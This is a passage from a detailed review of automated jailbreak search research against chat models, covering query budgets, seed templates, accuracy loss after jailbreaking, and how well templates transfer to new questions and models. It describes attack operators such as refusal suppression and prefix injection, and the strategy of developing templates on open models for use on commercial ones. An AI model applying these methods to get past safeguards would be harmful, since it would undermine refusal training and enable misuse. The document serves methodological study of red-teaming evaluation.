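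A fuzzer's score for single questions should therefore be compared with a control that sends the plain question as many times as the search sends prompts. This would separate the effect of the rewritten templates from the effect of repeated attempts. Yu and colleagues report no such control for their 500-query searches. A plain question can succeed even when sent only once. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that older models answered a considerable share of the questions in a widely used benchmark without any jailbreak, and newer models still answered some, possibly because developers' policies no longer forbid them.

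The number of attempts also affects comparisons between attacks. On Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues first recorded success rates of 64 per cent for an attack that rewrites the request and 32 per cent for the one with nested fictional scenes. They then gave the fictional attack five responses instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. The fictional attack's rate rose to 66 per cent and the rewriting attack's fell to 16 per cent. The rewriting attack also had fewer starting points after the change, so the number of responses explains only part of the reversal.

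Yu and colleagues count the queries a search makes for each question until it succeeds or reaches its query limit. If a search succeeds on nine questions with 100 queries each and spends 500 on a tenth without success, the average is 140. Leaving out the failure would lower it to 100, so two studies that treat failures differently can report different averages for the same search. The 2024 paper also counts tokens, since a long template takes more of them to write and send than a short one.

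Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on success rates that aren't comparable. The fuzzers' published rates aren't comparable either. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets, which would show whether an attack is better or has just had more attempts.

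### Whether the answers are any good

A response can be specific and convincing but wrong. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found that jailbreaks that get past refusal training tend to make the model less capable. A judge may not notice the resulting errors, because checking a technical answer can require expertise that the judge lacks.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) avoids this difficulty by using questions with known answers. The researchers made Llama 3.1 70B refuse questions from two test sets, one of school mathematics problems and one of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They then jailbroke the model and marked its answers. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

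tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy includes only the questions the model answered, so a failed jailbreak doesn't count as a wrong answer. Suppose the colour-refusing model got 90 per cent of colours right before its refusal training, and a template gets it to answer 80 out of 100 questions, 60 of them correctly. The attack success rate is 80 per cent and the jailbroken accuracy is 60/80, or 75 per cent. The jailbreak tax is (90 − 75)/90, or about 17 per cent.

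Jailbreaks appear to reduce accuracy less in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to several Claude models and measured their accuracy on five benchmarks. On average, a jailbroken model performed about as well as a normal model one or two capability levels below it. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking lost less. Even when jailbroken, it beat the unmodified Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks and came within a few points of Opus 4.5 on four.

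Some of the 28 jailbreaks encode the question in a cipher, and accuracy fell more steeply once a model could no longer decode the text. A fuzzer's templates leave the question in plain language, so they should avoid that loss, but a long story could still distract the model from the question. Measuring any loss of accuracy would require running the templates on questions with known answers, but GPTFUZZER's success rates measure only whether the model complied.

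## What the search finds on a single model

How much a search can add depends on how well the model already resists the human-written templates. Yu and colleagues measured this resistance in 2023 by trying all 77 templates with 100 questions on three chat models, each set to always give the same response to the same prompt.

| Model | Questions broken by any template | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) | Working templates per question | Templates that never worked |
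|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 57.07 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 100 | 99 | 100 | 22.38 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 54 | 20 | 47 | 0.96 | 47 |

One template copied from the internet already worked on ChatGPT for 99 of the 100 questions, so a search could improve on it very little. Llama 2 was much harder to jailbreak, which Yu and colleagues attribute to Meta's extensive safety training, so they ran most of their searches on that model.

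### Good seeds and bad seeds

Yu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of the 46 questions on which every template had failed against Llama 2. Each search stopped at the first success or after 500 queries. They did this with each of four seed pools, and also used each pool for a joint search on all 100 questions, with the usual 50,000 queries.

| Seeds | Number of seeds | Resistant questions broken (of 46) | Average queries | Joint search, top-1 (%) | Joint search, top-5 (%) |
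|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All templates | 77 | 43 | 177.54 | 60 | 87 |
| Worked at least once | 30 | 45 | 105.62 | 47 | 90 |
| Five best | 5 | 46 | 22.47 | 57 | 96 |
| Never worked | 47 | 21 | 358.91 | 53 | 93 |

The choice of seeds made a large difference in the separate searches. The seeds that had never worked needed 16 times as many queries as the five best and still failed on 25 questions. The five best seeds also provide good evidence that rewriting helps, beyond the effect of making more attempts. For each of the 46 questions, 77 attempts with the original templates had failed, but rewritten templates succeeded after an average of only 22 queries.

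These separate searches did not use the feedback loop. Each search stopped at the first successful variant, so the pool never grew. If each search began with a fresh pool, every successful template was a single rewrite of a human-written one, and the selection rule had no earlier successes to draw on.

The numbers fit this account. If every query succeeds independently with probability *p*, a search with a limit of 500 uses on average

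(1 − (1 − p)^500) / p

queries. Breaking 21 of 46 questions implies a *p* of about 0.12 per cent, which predicts an average of 375 queries. The actual average was 359. For the search with all 77 seeds, *p* is about 0.54 per cent and the predicted average is 172, compared with an actual 178.

The success rate was only 0.12 per cent, so the judge's false positives could account for all 21 successes. The judge recorded no successes among the 4,700 responses to those 47 templates in their original form, which suggests a lower error rate, but Yu and colleagues had picked the templates because they had no recorded successes. With the five best seeds, about 4.5 per cent of queries succeeded, so occasional errors are a much less likely explanation.

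In the joint searches, the seeds mattered far less. Seeds that had never worked led to a top-5 success rate of 93 per cent, higher than the full pool's. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger budget made up for the poor seeds, but 50,000 queries for 100 questions is 500 per question, the same as in the separate searches. To reach 93 per cent, the five best new templates must have broken at least 39 of the 46 resistant questions, even if they broke all 54 easier ones. The separate searches broke 21 of the resistant questions.

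A likelier explanation is that progress on one question helps with others. Suppose the colour-refusing model reveals the sky's colour more easily than a lemon's. A search on the lemon question alone discards a variant that works only for the sky question, but a joint search keeps it, and rewriting it again may produce a template that also works for the lemon question.

The joint searches don't give enough evidence to rank the four seed pools, because Yu and colleagues report only one result for each. In those results, seeds that had worked before led to a lower top-1 success rate than seeds that had never worked.

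They also ran joint searches on the other two models, starting only from templates that had failed on every question. On ChatGPT, three such seeds were enough to produce one template that worked on all 100 questions. Vicuna-7B had only one such seed. Its best template worked on about 40 per cent of the questions, and its best five together on just over 65 per cent, although Vicuna was the easiest of the three models to break. A lack of variety probably held the search back, because crossover initially had no second template to combine with the seed.

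Yu and colleagues conclude that failed templates can still contain useful techniques. Some templates may be too weak in their original form, and others may fail because the developer trained the model to refuse their exact text.

### Questions that no seed could break

Yu and colleagues built the harder question set for the 2024 paper by sampling from two public datasets until they had 100 questions for which all 77 templates failed against both Llama-2-7B-Chat and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125.

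With up to 500 queries for each question, the search broke about 97 of the 100 questions on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 90 on Llama 2, averaged over five runs. (The paper gives the first figure as 96.85, which can't be the exact average of five whole numbers.) The search used 225 queries and about 64,000 tokens per question on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 345 queries and about 83,000 tokens on Llama 2. At the prices of the time, those tokens cost roughly 5 and 6 US cents per question, or about five or six dollars to test a model on the whole set.

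These averages don't fit the simple calculation that worked for 2023. Independent attempts with the same overall success rates would have needed only about 140 and 200 queries. The successes came later than that, and the paper doesn't explain why.

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the joint search's best template worked on 89.2 per cent of the questions and its best five on 93.1 per cent, compared with 57.8 and 85.0 per cent on Llama 2. So a single rewritten template could work on most of a question set on which every human-written template had failed.

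### A rerun with 20 queries per question

Goel and colleagues at Amazon Web Services compared GPTFUZZER with their own TurboFuzzLLM on 200 questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Each search had 4,000 queries, or 20 per question, compared with the 500 that Yu and colleagues allowed. To make the comparison fairer, they gave GPTFUZZER the same rewriting model and judge as TurboFuzzLLM, along with their engineering improvements, such as dropping a question once a template succeeds on it.

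| Target model | GPTFUZZER, questions broken (%) | TurboFuzzLLM, questions broken (%) | GPTFUZZER, queries per jailbreak | TurboFuzzLLM, queries per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28 | 98 | 73.32 | 20.31 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 34 | 100 | 60.27 | 14.43 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58 | 100 | 34.79 | 13.79 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 100 | 3.12 | 2.84 |
| Gemma 7B | 100 | 100 | 13.10 | 6.88 |
| Gemma 2B | 36 | 100 | 57.13 | 10.15 |

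Queries per jailbreak is the total number of queries divided by the number of questions broken. When a search uses its whole budget, this figure only restates the success rate. On GPT-4o, for example, GPTFUZZER broke 56 questions, so its budget of 4,000 queries works out to about 71 per jailbreak. The figure is more informative where both systems broke every question. In those cases, TurboFuzzLLM needed about half as many queries as GPTFUZZER on Gemma 7B, but only 9 per cent fewer on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

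GPTFUZZER could do little searching with this budget. On GPT-4o, it had to try each template on at least 144 unbroken questions, so it could test fewer than 30 templates. Yu and colleagues' joint searches tested about 500. When Goel and colleagues raised the budget to 20,000 queries, GPTFUZZER's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 28 to 69 per cent. With the larger budget, TurboFuzzLLM broke all 200 questions after about 5,900 queries.

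TurboFuzzLLM was less effective against the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It jailbroke the model on 80 per cent of the questions with 4,000 queries and on all of them with about 8,000. It succeeded on 99.5 per cent of the questions against R2D2, a model that the HarmBench researchers had trained to resist attacks that add optimised strings of characters to a request. That training evidently gave little protection against mutated templates.

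### Saving queries and adding operators

Goel and colleagues removed parts of TurboFuzzLLM to find out which ones mattered on GPT-4o. All the versions in the table had 4,000 queries.

| Version | Questions broken (%) |
|---|---|
| Full TurboFuzzLLM | 98 |
| No initial test of the original templates | 93 |
| No learned selection | 76 |
| No new operators | 54 |
| No early abandonment and no initial test | 42 |
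| No early abandonment | 31 |
| GPTFUZZER | 28 |

Removing early abandonment, the rule for dropping failing templates, caused the largest loss. With 200 questions left, a useless template uses 20 queries under this rule and 200 without it. The same number of queries can therefore test up to ten times as many useless templates.

The rule sometimes abandons a template that would have been useful. One that works on 10 per cent of the questions will fail on the first 20 with probability

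0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

TurboFuzzLLM partly makes up for this with an operator that leaves a template unchanged, so a later round can try the template on questions skipped earlier.

The system did worse without early abandonment (31 per cent) than without both early abandonment and the initial test (42 per cent). The query budget may explain this. Without early abandonment, the initial test uses one query per unbroken question for each original template. At least 138 questions remained unbroken, so 4,000 queries would cover fewer than 30 templates. If TurboFuzzLLM starts with the same 77 templates as GPTFUZZER, this version used all its queries on the original templates and never rewrote any of them.

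The drop from 98 to 31 per cent would then exaggerate the value of early abandonment. A better comparison leaves out the initial test on both sides. Success then falls from 93 to 42 per cent, still a loss of 51 points.

Three of the new operators also mattered. *Transfer mutation* shows the rewriting model how an earlier template changed into a successful one and asks it to make the same kind of change to another template. Success fell to 61 per cent without it. *Refusal suppression* adds rules that discourage the usual forms of refusal, and removing it lowered success to 69 per cent. *Prefix injection* adds the start of an agreeable reply, and success was 83 per cent without it. The other two operators made little difference. *Few shots* gives the rewriting model three successful templates from the same family as examples, and removing it lowered success by 5 points. *Expand after* adds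 text at the end, and removing it lowered success by 3 points.

Refusal suppression and prefix injection are fixed pieces of text that researchers already knew about in 2023. GPTFUZZER had no operator that reliably added either one, so part of TurboFuzzLLM's advantage came from supplying known techniques that GPTFUZZER could find only by chance.

The experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of saving queries from that of better operators, because Goel and colleagues didn't test GPTFUZZER with early abandonment as its only change. With GPTFUZZER's five operators, the query-saving rules and learned selection together raised success from 28 to 54 per cent. Success was 42 per cent with the new operators and learned selection but no query-saving rules. Saving queries therefore seems at least as important as the new operators at this budget, and the two work best together, since new operators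 help only if the search has enough queries left to test the templates they produce.

GPTFUZZER also reached a higher success rate with 20,000 queries (69 per cent) than either of those partial systems did with 4,000. So a low success rate on a small budget can mean that a search wastes queries, even if its operators can produce working templates.

### Newer models

Few published studies rerun GPTFUZZER on models from 2025 or later. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* includes a rerun on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, and five older models. The rerun allowed 80 queries for each of 100 questions and used GPT-OSS-20B as the rewriting model. The paper also includes a control that Yu and colleagues did not run, which sent each plain question 80 times.

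| Target model | GPTFUZZER, questions broken (%) | Plain question repeated, questions broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 73 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 39 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 9 |

GPTFUZZER clearly beat repetition on GPT-4o and both Llama models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo it had almost no advantage, and on Vicuna-7B and Claude Sonnet 4 it did worse than the plain question.

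The result for Llama 2 is well below the 90 per cent in the 2024 paper, but the smaller query budget could explain most of the difference. If each query succeeded at the rate implied by the 2023 search with all 77 seeds, 80 queries would break about 35 per cent of the resistant questions.

The old templates seem to have made refusals more likely on Claude Sonnet 4. Three well-known persona templates had a similar effect in the same study. With five attempts per question, they succeeded on none of the questions with GPT-4o and at most 1 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Asking the questions without a template succeeded on 7 per cent with GPT-4o and 5 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. *CASCADE* suggests that developers have trained newer models to refuse fixed personas like these.

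Claude Sonnet 4 was still vulnerable to other templates. SequentialBreak, an attack with three fixed templates, succeeded on 60 per cent of the questions with 36 queries each. GPTFUZZER's poor result may therefore be due to the age of its seeds. It may also be due to the small query budget, since 80 queries allow only about one rewrite of each of the 77 seeds. A search with 50,000 queries could do better.

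Studies of other attacks suggest that newer models differ widely in how well they resist an automated search, even when they all resist direct jailbreaks. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 for robustness. Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 all scored about 95 or higher against a collection of direct jailbreaks. Against PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising its prompt in response to the target's answers, Claude 4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 75 and Gemini 3 scored 20.

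*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as those with a success rate above 75 per cent in at least one area of misuse. Top-1 success measures something similar for templates. The searches found many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though more searching might still find one.

Adapting to the target doesn't always help much. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges found the response harmful. A persuasive rewording, sent once without feedback, succeeded in 0.42 per cent of attempts on Fable 5, 3.00 per cent on Opus 4.8 and 7.63 per cent on Fable 5.1. On Fable 5.1, the per-attempt success rate of a full tree search was within one percentage point of the rewording's.

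## Whether templates work on other questions and models

A search can use tens of thousands of queries, so its templates are more useful if they also work on questions the search didn't use or models it never queried. Researchers call this transfer. Suppose a search finds that the pub-quiz template makes the colour-refusing model reveal the colour of a lemon. Trying the template with a question about the colour of bricks tests transfer to a new question, and sending the lemon version to another company's colour-refusing model tests transfer to a new model.

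A developer testing its own model mainly needs templates that work on new questions. Transfer to new models matters more to attackers. They could search for templates on a free open model, where nobody limits their queries, and then use them on a commercial one.

### New questions for the same model

Goel and colleagues ran their searches on 200 questions from HarmBench. They then tried the templates from each search, unchanged, on 100 questions from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark. They tested each set of templates only on the model used in its search. A version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned by the HarmBench researchers judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of JailbreakBench questions on which the templates succeeded.

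| Model | Templates from the search | Best template (%) | Best five (%) | Whole set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38 | 69 | 92 | 97 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 28 | 76 | 93 | 95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26 | 82 | 98 | 99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 7B | 30 | 75 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B | 27 | 84 | 99 | 99 |

The templates seem to have lost little effectiveness on the new questions. The search on GPT-4o had found working jailbreaks for 98 per cent of the HarmBench questions, and its templates together worked on 97 per cent of the new ones. The difference doesn't measure the loss exactly, because the search had a limited budget, whereas in the test every template could be tried on every question.

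Repetition alone can't explain the whole-set figure for GPT-4o, which allows up to 38 attempts per question. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* used the same 100 questions and also a HarmBench judge, and repeating the plain question 80 times broke only 11 per cent on GPT-4o. Repetition worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where five attempts broke 46 per cent of the questions, but Goel and colleagues' five best templates broke all of them. The two studies may have used different versions of these models, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much.

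The success of the best single template is harder to interpret. If Goel and colleagues chose that template by its results on the new questions, instead of carrying over the best one from the search, the figures are somewhat too high. The two benchmarks also cover many of the same kinds of harm, so a new question may closely resemble an old one.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* took more care to separate its questions. It drew 11,279 questions from seven benchmarks and its own additions, and removed nine test questions that also appeared in the data used for learning or tuning. Its program used 9,036 questions to learn which of 70 known jailbreaks to prefer, then applied those preferences to 1,239 others. The preferences stayed fixed during the test in one version of the attack and kept changing in another. At its best, the attack reached an average success rate of 97 per cent across 15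 open models. The study tested a choice among existing jailbreaks rather than newly written templates, but it also supports the conclusion that what works on one large set of questions usually works on another.

Searching with many questions favours templates that transfer to other questions, because a template that works on only one gets a low score. AutoDAN's prompts, each developed for a single question, transferred less well.

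### Searching on three models at once

Yu and colleagues tested transfer to new questions and new models together. For the 2023 preprint, they ran one search on ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B at once. The program combined each new template with 100 questions and sent the prompts to all three models. Each template therefore took 300 queries, so the limit of 80,000 queries allowed about 266 new templates. A template joined the pool only if it succeeded on at least one question with each model.

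When the budget ran out, the researchers took the five templates with the highest success rates over all 300 responses and tested them on another 100 questions from the same source. They ran these tests on the three models used in the search and on nine others.

A template can join the pool with only one success on the most resistant model. Suppose a search runs on three colour-refusing models. The paint-shop template succeeds on 90, 80 and 0 per cent of the questions, the pub quiz on 95, 80 and 5 per cent, and the memoir on 50 per cent with every model. The program discards the paint shop because it never succeeds on the third model, but would have kept it if the judge had wrongly counted one of that model's answers as a success. The pub quiz ranks first with an average of 60 per cent, ahead of the memoir's 50, although it hardly works on the third model.

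On the new questions, the five templates together broke 100 per cent on two of the source models, ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B. They also did well on the nine models outside the search:

| Model outside the search | Top-5 success, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 100% |
| Baichuan-13B | 100% |
| PaLM 2 | Over 96% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Over 90% |
| Claude 2 | Over 90% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | About 80% |
| Bard | Over 60% |
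| GPT-4 | Over 60% |

The ninth was Llama-2-13B-Chat, whose result the preprint shows only in a chart. Bard was Google's chatbot at the time, and PaLM 2 was an earlier Google language model. The preprint's introduction gives slightly lower figures for two models, 95 per cent for PaLM 2 and 90 per cent for Claude 2.

Yu and colleagues compared these templates with five alternatives:

- the plain question
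- the plain question after the opening words of an agreeable reply
- GCG, which uses a model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes compliance more likely
- the five best human-written templates
- a simplified version of Masterkey, in which ChatGPT rewrote the best human-written template five times

The searched templates did best on every model. On the commercial models, the human-written templates came second, ahead of GCG. The rewrites did about as well as the human-written templates, which suggests that rewording without feedback adds little.

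The searched templates had their largest gain on the Llama 2 family. The best five rewrites together succeeded on fewer than 20 per cent of the questions there, and most other methods did even worse, so the searched templates led by about 60 points on Llama-2-70B-Chat. They had an advantage on this family because the search had used feedback from its smallest member, while the rewrites had used no feedback.

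### The 2024 rerun

For the conference paper, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150,000 queries, enough for about 500 new templates, and averaged the results over five runs. The program rewarded a template only if it succeeded at least once on each of the three source models. The test covered twelve models that the search had not queried.

The best five templates together succeeded on more than 80 per cent of the questions for seven of the twelve models: Vicuna-13B, Baichuan-13B, ChatGLM2-6B, the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, Claude 1.2 and PaLM 2. The best single template succeeded on more than 40 per cent for eight models. Both success rates were lowest on Gemini 1.0, which Google had released in December 2023. Yu and colleagues suggest that Google had probably tested it extensively for such weaknesses.

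Claude 2 is not among the seven models above 80 per cent, although the 2023 templates had worked on over 90 per cent of the questions put to it. In 2023 the researchers had no API access to Claude 2, PaLM 2 or Bard, so they entered the prompts through the websites. The rerun also included a newer version of ChatGPT as a source model. Any of these differences, or chance in the single 2023 search, could explain the drop.

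### Templates chosen because they transfer

Both experiments show that a search can find templates that work on models it never queried. They don't show how well a template developed on one model works on others, because the program removed templates that worked on only one or two of the source models. It might have discarded many templates for each one it kept.

A direct test would run three separate searches, one on each source model, and try the best templates from each on the same new models. If each search had the same budget as the joint search, the test would also show how much the joint search helps. Neither paper reports such a comparison.

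Some of the test models are also related to the source models. Three of the twelve in the rerun, Vicuna-13B and the two larger Llama 2 models, are larger versions of source models. Top-5 success exceeded 80 per cent on all three, but on only four of the other nine. One of those nine, GPT-4, comes from the same developer as a source model. With so few models, this is weak evidence that templates transfer better within a model family, but the success rates on unrelated models are the better guide to transfer in general.

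The top-5 figures are also generous, since five mediocre templates can together succeed on most of the questions. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) measured a similar effect with PAIR by giving the model that revises the prompts three different sets of instructions. The best set succeeded on 69 per cent of the questions on Mistral-7B and 75 per cent on Qwen3-0.6B, while the three together succeeded on 88 and 93 per cent. Yu and colleagues' single-template results are more relevant to an attacker who can make only one attempt, and these were at or below 40 per cent on four of the twelve models.

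All twelve models date from February 2024 or earlier. Judging whether the templates work on current models requires later studies, but few of those use GPTFUZZER's templates.

### Templates developed on one model

*X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test. Its templates turn a multi-message conversation into a single prompt, so each template has several gaps instead of one. The search started with three handmade formats. A language model proposed new ones based on earlier results with GPT-4.1, and after five rounds the search had added two.

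They then tried all five templates on five models, with 100 prompts for each combination of template and model. The judge, GPT-4.1, scored each response from 0 to 1 without being told which model had written it. A score of at least 0.7 counted as a jailbreak.

| Target model | Average success over five templates (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 64.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (source model) | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.0 |
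| GPT-5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 |

The templates did as well on Qwen3-235B as on the source model, but about 17 points worse on Claude Sonnet 4. On the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they failed in all 500 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 0.6 per cent would be unlikely to produce that result. Kim and colleagues call the two models "immune" but add that this describes only their sample and threshold. Their judge tended to give longer responses higher scores, which could make a model that answers briefly look more resistant than it is.

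The search contributed little to the transfer. Averaged over all five models, the two new templates succeeded in 36.6 and 33.2 per cent of attempts, and the three hand-made ones in 34.6, 35.8 and 36.0 per cent. The experiment shows that this kind of format can transfer to some models, but it does not show that searching for new formats makes transfer more likely.

An older experiment succeeded more consistently. *GUARD* (2025) developed role-play scenarios on one model and reused them on others, including Vicuna-13B, LongChat-7B and Llama 2 7B. Success rates were around 75 per cent on the Llama-based models and usually higher than PAIR's. These targets all date from 2023, when human-written templates also worked on many models.

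### How much of the gain transfers

A high success rate on a new model doesn't prove that the search helped there, because the starting prompts might have worked just as well. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that help separate the search's effect from that of the starting prompts. Its search starts with prompts from a language model fine-tuned to write attacks, adjusts their internal numerical form using gradients from an open model, and converts the result back into text. Each prompt contains a particular harmful request, so the prompts are not reusable templates.

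The researchers ran the search once on Qwen2.5-14B and sent the resulting prompts to other models. They also ran the search separately on each open model. One judge model with a fixed threshold assessed all the responses. The table gives percentage success rates for the version of the search designed for the highest success.

| Target model | Starting prompts | Searched on Qwen2.5-14B | Searched on the target |
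|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4 | 34.1 | 61.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.1 | 35.7 | 50.1 |
| Gemma 3 9B | 15.7 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Yi 6B | 33.8 | 48.1 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35.4 | 52.7 | 71.6 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the prompts found by searching on Qwen2.5-14B gained 12.7 points over the starting prompts, about a third of the 39.8 points gained by searching on Llama itself. Across the six models, this share ranges from about a third to a half.

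The transferred prompts did not clearly work better on models from the source model's family. They succeeded least often on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller version of the source model. They succeeded most often on Qwen3.5 9B, a later member of the family, but the starting prompts also succeeded most often on that model. A model's general vulnerability to attacks seems to matter more in this table than its relationship to the source model.

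Wu and colleagues also ran a second version of the search, which favours prompts whose score changes a lot when their internal form changes slightly. On Qwen2.5-14B itself, this version was less successful than the first, with 58.0 compared with 64.5 per cent on the researchers' own prompts. But it was more successful on every new model. The three commercial models resisted both versions better than most of the open ones did:

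| Commercial target | First version (%) | Second version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.9 | 43.5 |

Success on the source model can therefore be a poor basis for choosing prompts for other models, but template fuzzers usually rank templates by it.

For all six open models, the second version's prompts succeeded more often when they came from Qwen2.5-14B than when the researchers had searched on the target itself. On Mistral 7B, for example, the transferred prompts succeeded 53.1 per cent of the time, compared with 34.9 per cent for direct search. This is hard to explain, because a search that can use the target's own gradients should normally have the advantage. The transfer and direct rates may therefore not be fully comparable. If they aren't, the estimate of a third to a half is only rough. Wu and colleagues note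 that they didn't separate the effects of model size, training and the filters that commercial services may add.

Both this study and Kim and colleagues' tested transferred prompts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts succeeded up to 43.5 per cent of the time in one study and never in the other. A result of zero can therefore depend on the type of attack and the judge's threshold as much as on the model.

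### The same jailbreaks on many models

Another way to study transfer is to try a fixed set of jailbreaks on many models and see whether the same ones succeed. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) did this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They collected ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 open models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, or about two million responses in total.

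A judge based on the StrongREJECT criteria gave each response a score between 0 and 1. For a prompt *P* with ten scores s_1 to s_10, the researchers calculated two values:

strength(P) = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_10) / 10

success(P) = the highest of s_1 to s_10

The study used a prompt's strength on one model to predict its success on another, where it counted as a jailbreak if its highest score was at least 0.5. Suppose a colour prompt has a strength of 0.8 on the first model, but on the second it gets nine refusals and one response that scores 0.6. It counts as having transferred, although it would usually fail in a single attempt.

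They measured how well the prediction worked by the probability that a prompt which succeeded on the second model had a higher strength on the first than a prompt which failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the first model doesn't help predict success on the second, and 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly. For each pair of models, they averaged the values for the two directions.

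A jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another well whenever the two models had similar internal representations of ordinary prompts. For less similar pairs, it predicted success well in some cases and poorly in others. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The measure compares the order of prompts, not their success rates, so it can be high even if only a few prompts succeed on the second model. It may also be high partly because some of the 33 methods are weak on every model. The study covers only open models, so it doesn't show whether the prediction works for commercial ones.

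A prompt may be strong on the source model because it works widely or because a search has fitted it to that model, and only a prompt that works widely should transfer well. This may explain why Angell and colleagues linked strength on the source model to transfer, while Wu and colleagues found better transfer for the version that was weaker there. Angell and colleagues' prediction test used a fixed collection that they had not tuned to any of the 20 models, whereas Wu and colleagues searched on the source model.

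*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* shows that the jailbreaks that work best on average across models are not always the best for a particular model. On OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models, letting the program learn which jailbreak to use raised success by about 40 per cent over the jailbreaks with the best average results.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested five attacks that use a substitute model to produce prompts for other models. Each attack had 15 queries per question, as did a baseline that asked the question plainly. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each succeeded.

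| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 44 |
| DSN | 93 | 97 | 30 | 94 | 13 | 2 |
| GCG | 100 | 42 | 40 | 99 | 15 | 2 |
| AmpleGCG | 98 | 19 | 26 | 98 | 16 | 5 |
| I-GCG | 91 | 3 | 8 | 74 | 8 | 2 |
| Plain question | 83 | 7 | 22 | 56 | 7 | 5 |

All five attacks did better than asking the question directly on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4o they gained at most nine points. On Claude Sonnet 4, four of the five did no better than asking directly, but the fifth, Adaptive, succeeded on 44 per cent of the questions. Adaptive also had the lowest score on Llama 2, a much older model. An attack's success rate on one model is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on another, even an older and apparently weaker one.

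The study also tested fixed templates that disguise the request as another task. One template, which presents the request as code to complete, succeeded on 97 per cent of questions on GPT-4o and 24 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4 with 36 queries per question, compared with 8 and 6 per cent for the plain questions. A method that reverses the text succeeded on 80 per cent of questions on GPT-4o and none on Claude Sonnet 4. These templates involve no search, but the results show that some reusable texts work on models from several developers. *CASCADE* switched off the models' reasoning for all these tests, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

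### Experiments with little or no transfer

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested attacks that add a specially prepared image to the request. The researchers prepared the image on Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, and used it on two large commercial models. On GPT-5, their attack raised the success rate from 24 per cent without an attack to 26 per cent. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30 to 20 per cent. Two earlier image attacks made no difference on GPT-5 and lowered the rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 20 and 16 per cent.

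These figures are all even, which suggests a test set of 50 requests. The gain on GPT-5 would then be one request and the loss on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be five, and both could easily be chance. The researchers attribute the poor transfer to the difference in size between the models but lacked the resources to test this with a larger source model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 30 per cent of these requests without any jailbreak, whereas Wu and colleagues' transferred prompts succeeded on at most 25.5 per cent of their own requests. The two studies used different requests, so the figures can't be compared directly. But unless a study also measures compliance without an attack, a transfer rate of 25 per cent could mean that the attack works, does nothing, or even makes refusals more likely.

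*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise concludes that jailbreaks developed on open models don't reliably work on proprietary ones. Its examples include PAIR's readable prompts as well as GCG's meaningless character strings, so readable jailbreaks can transfer poorly too.

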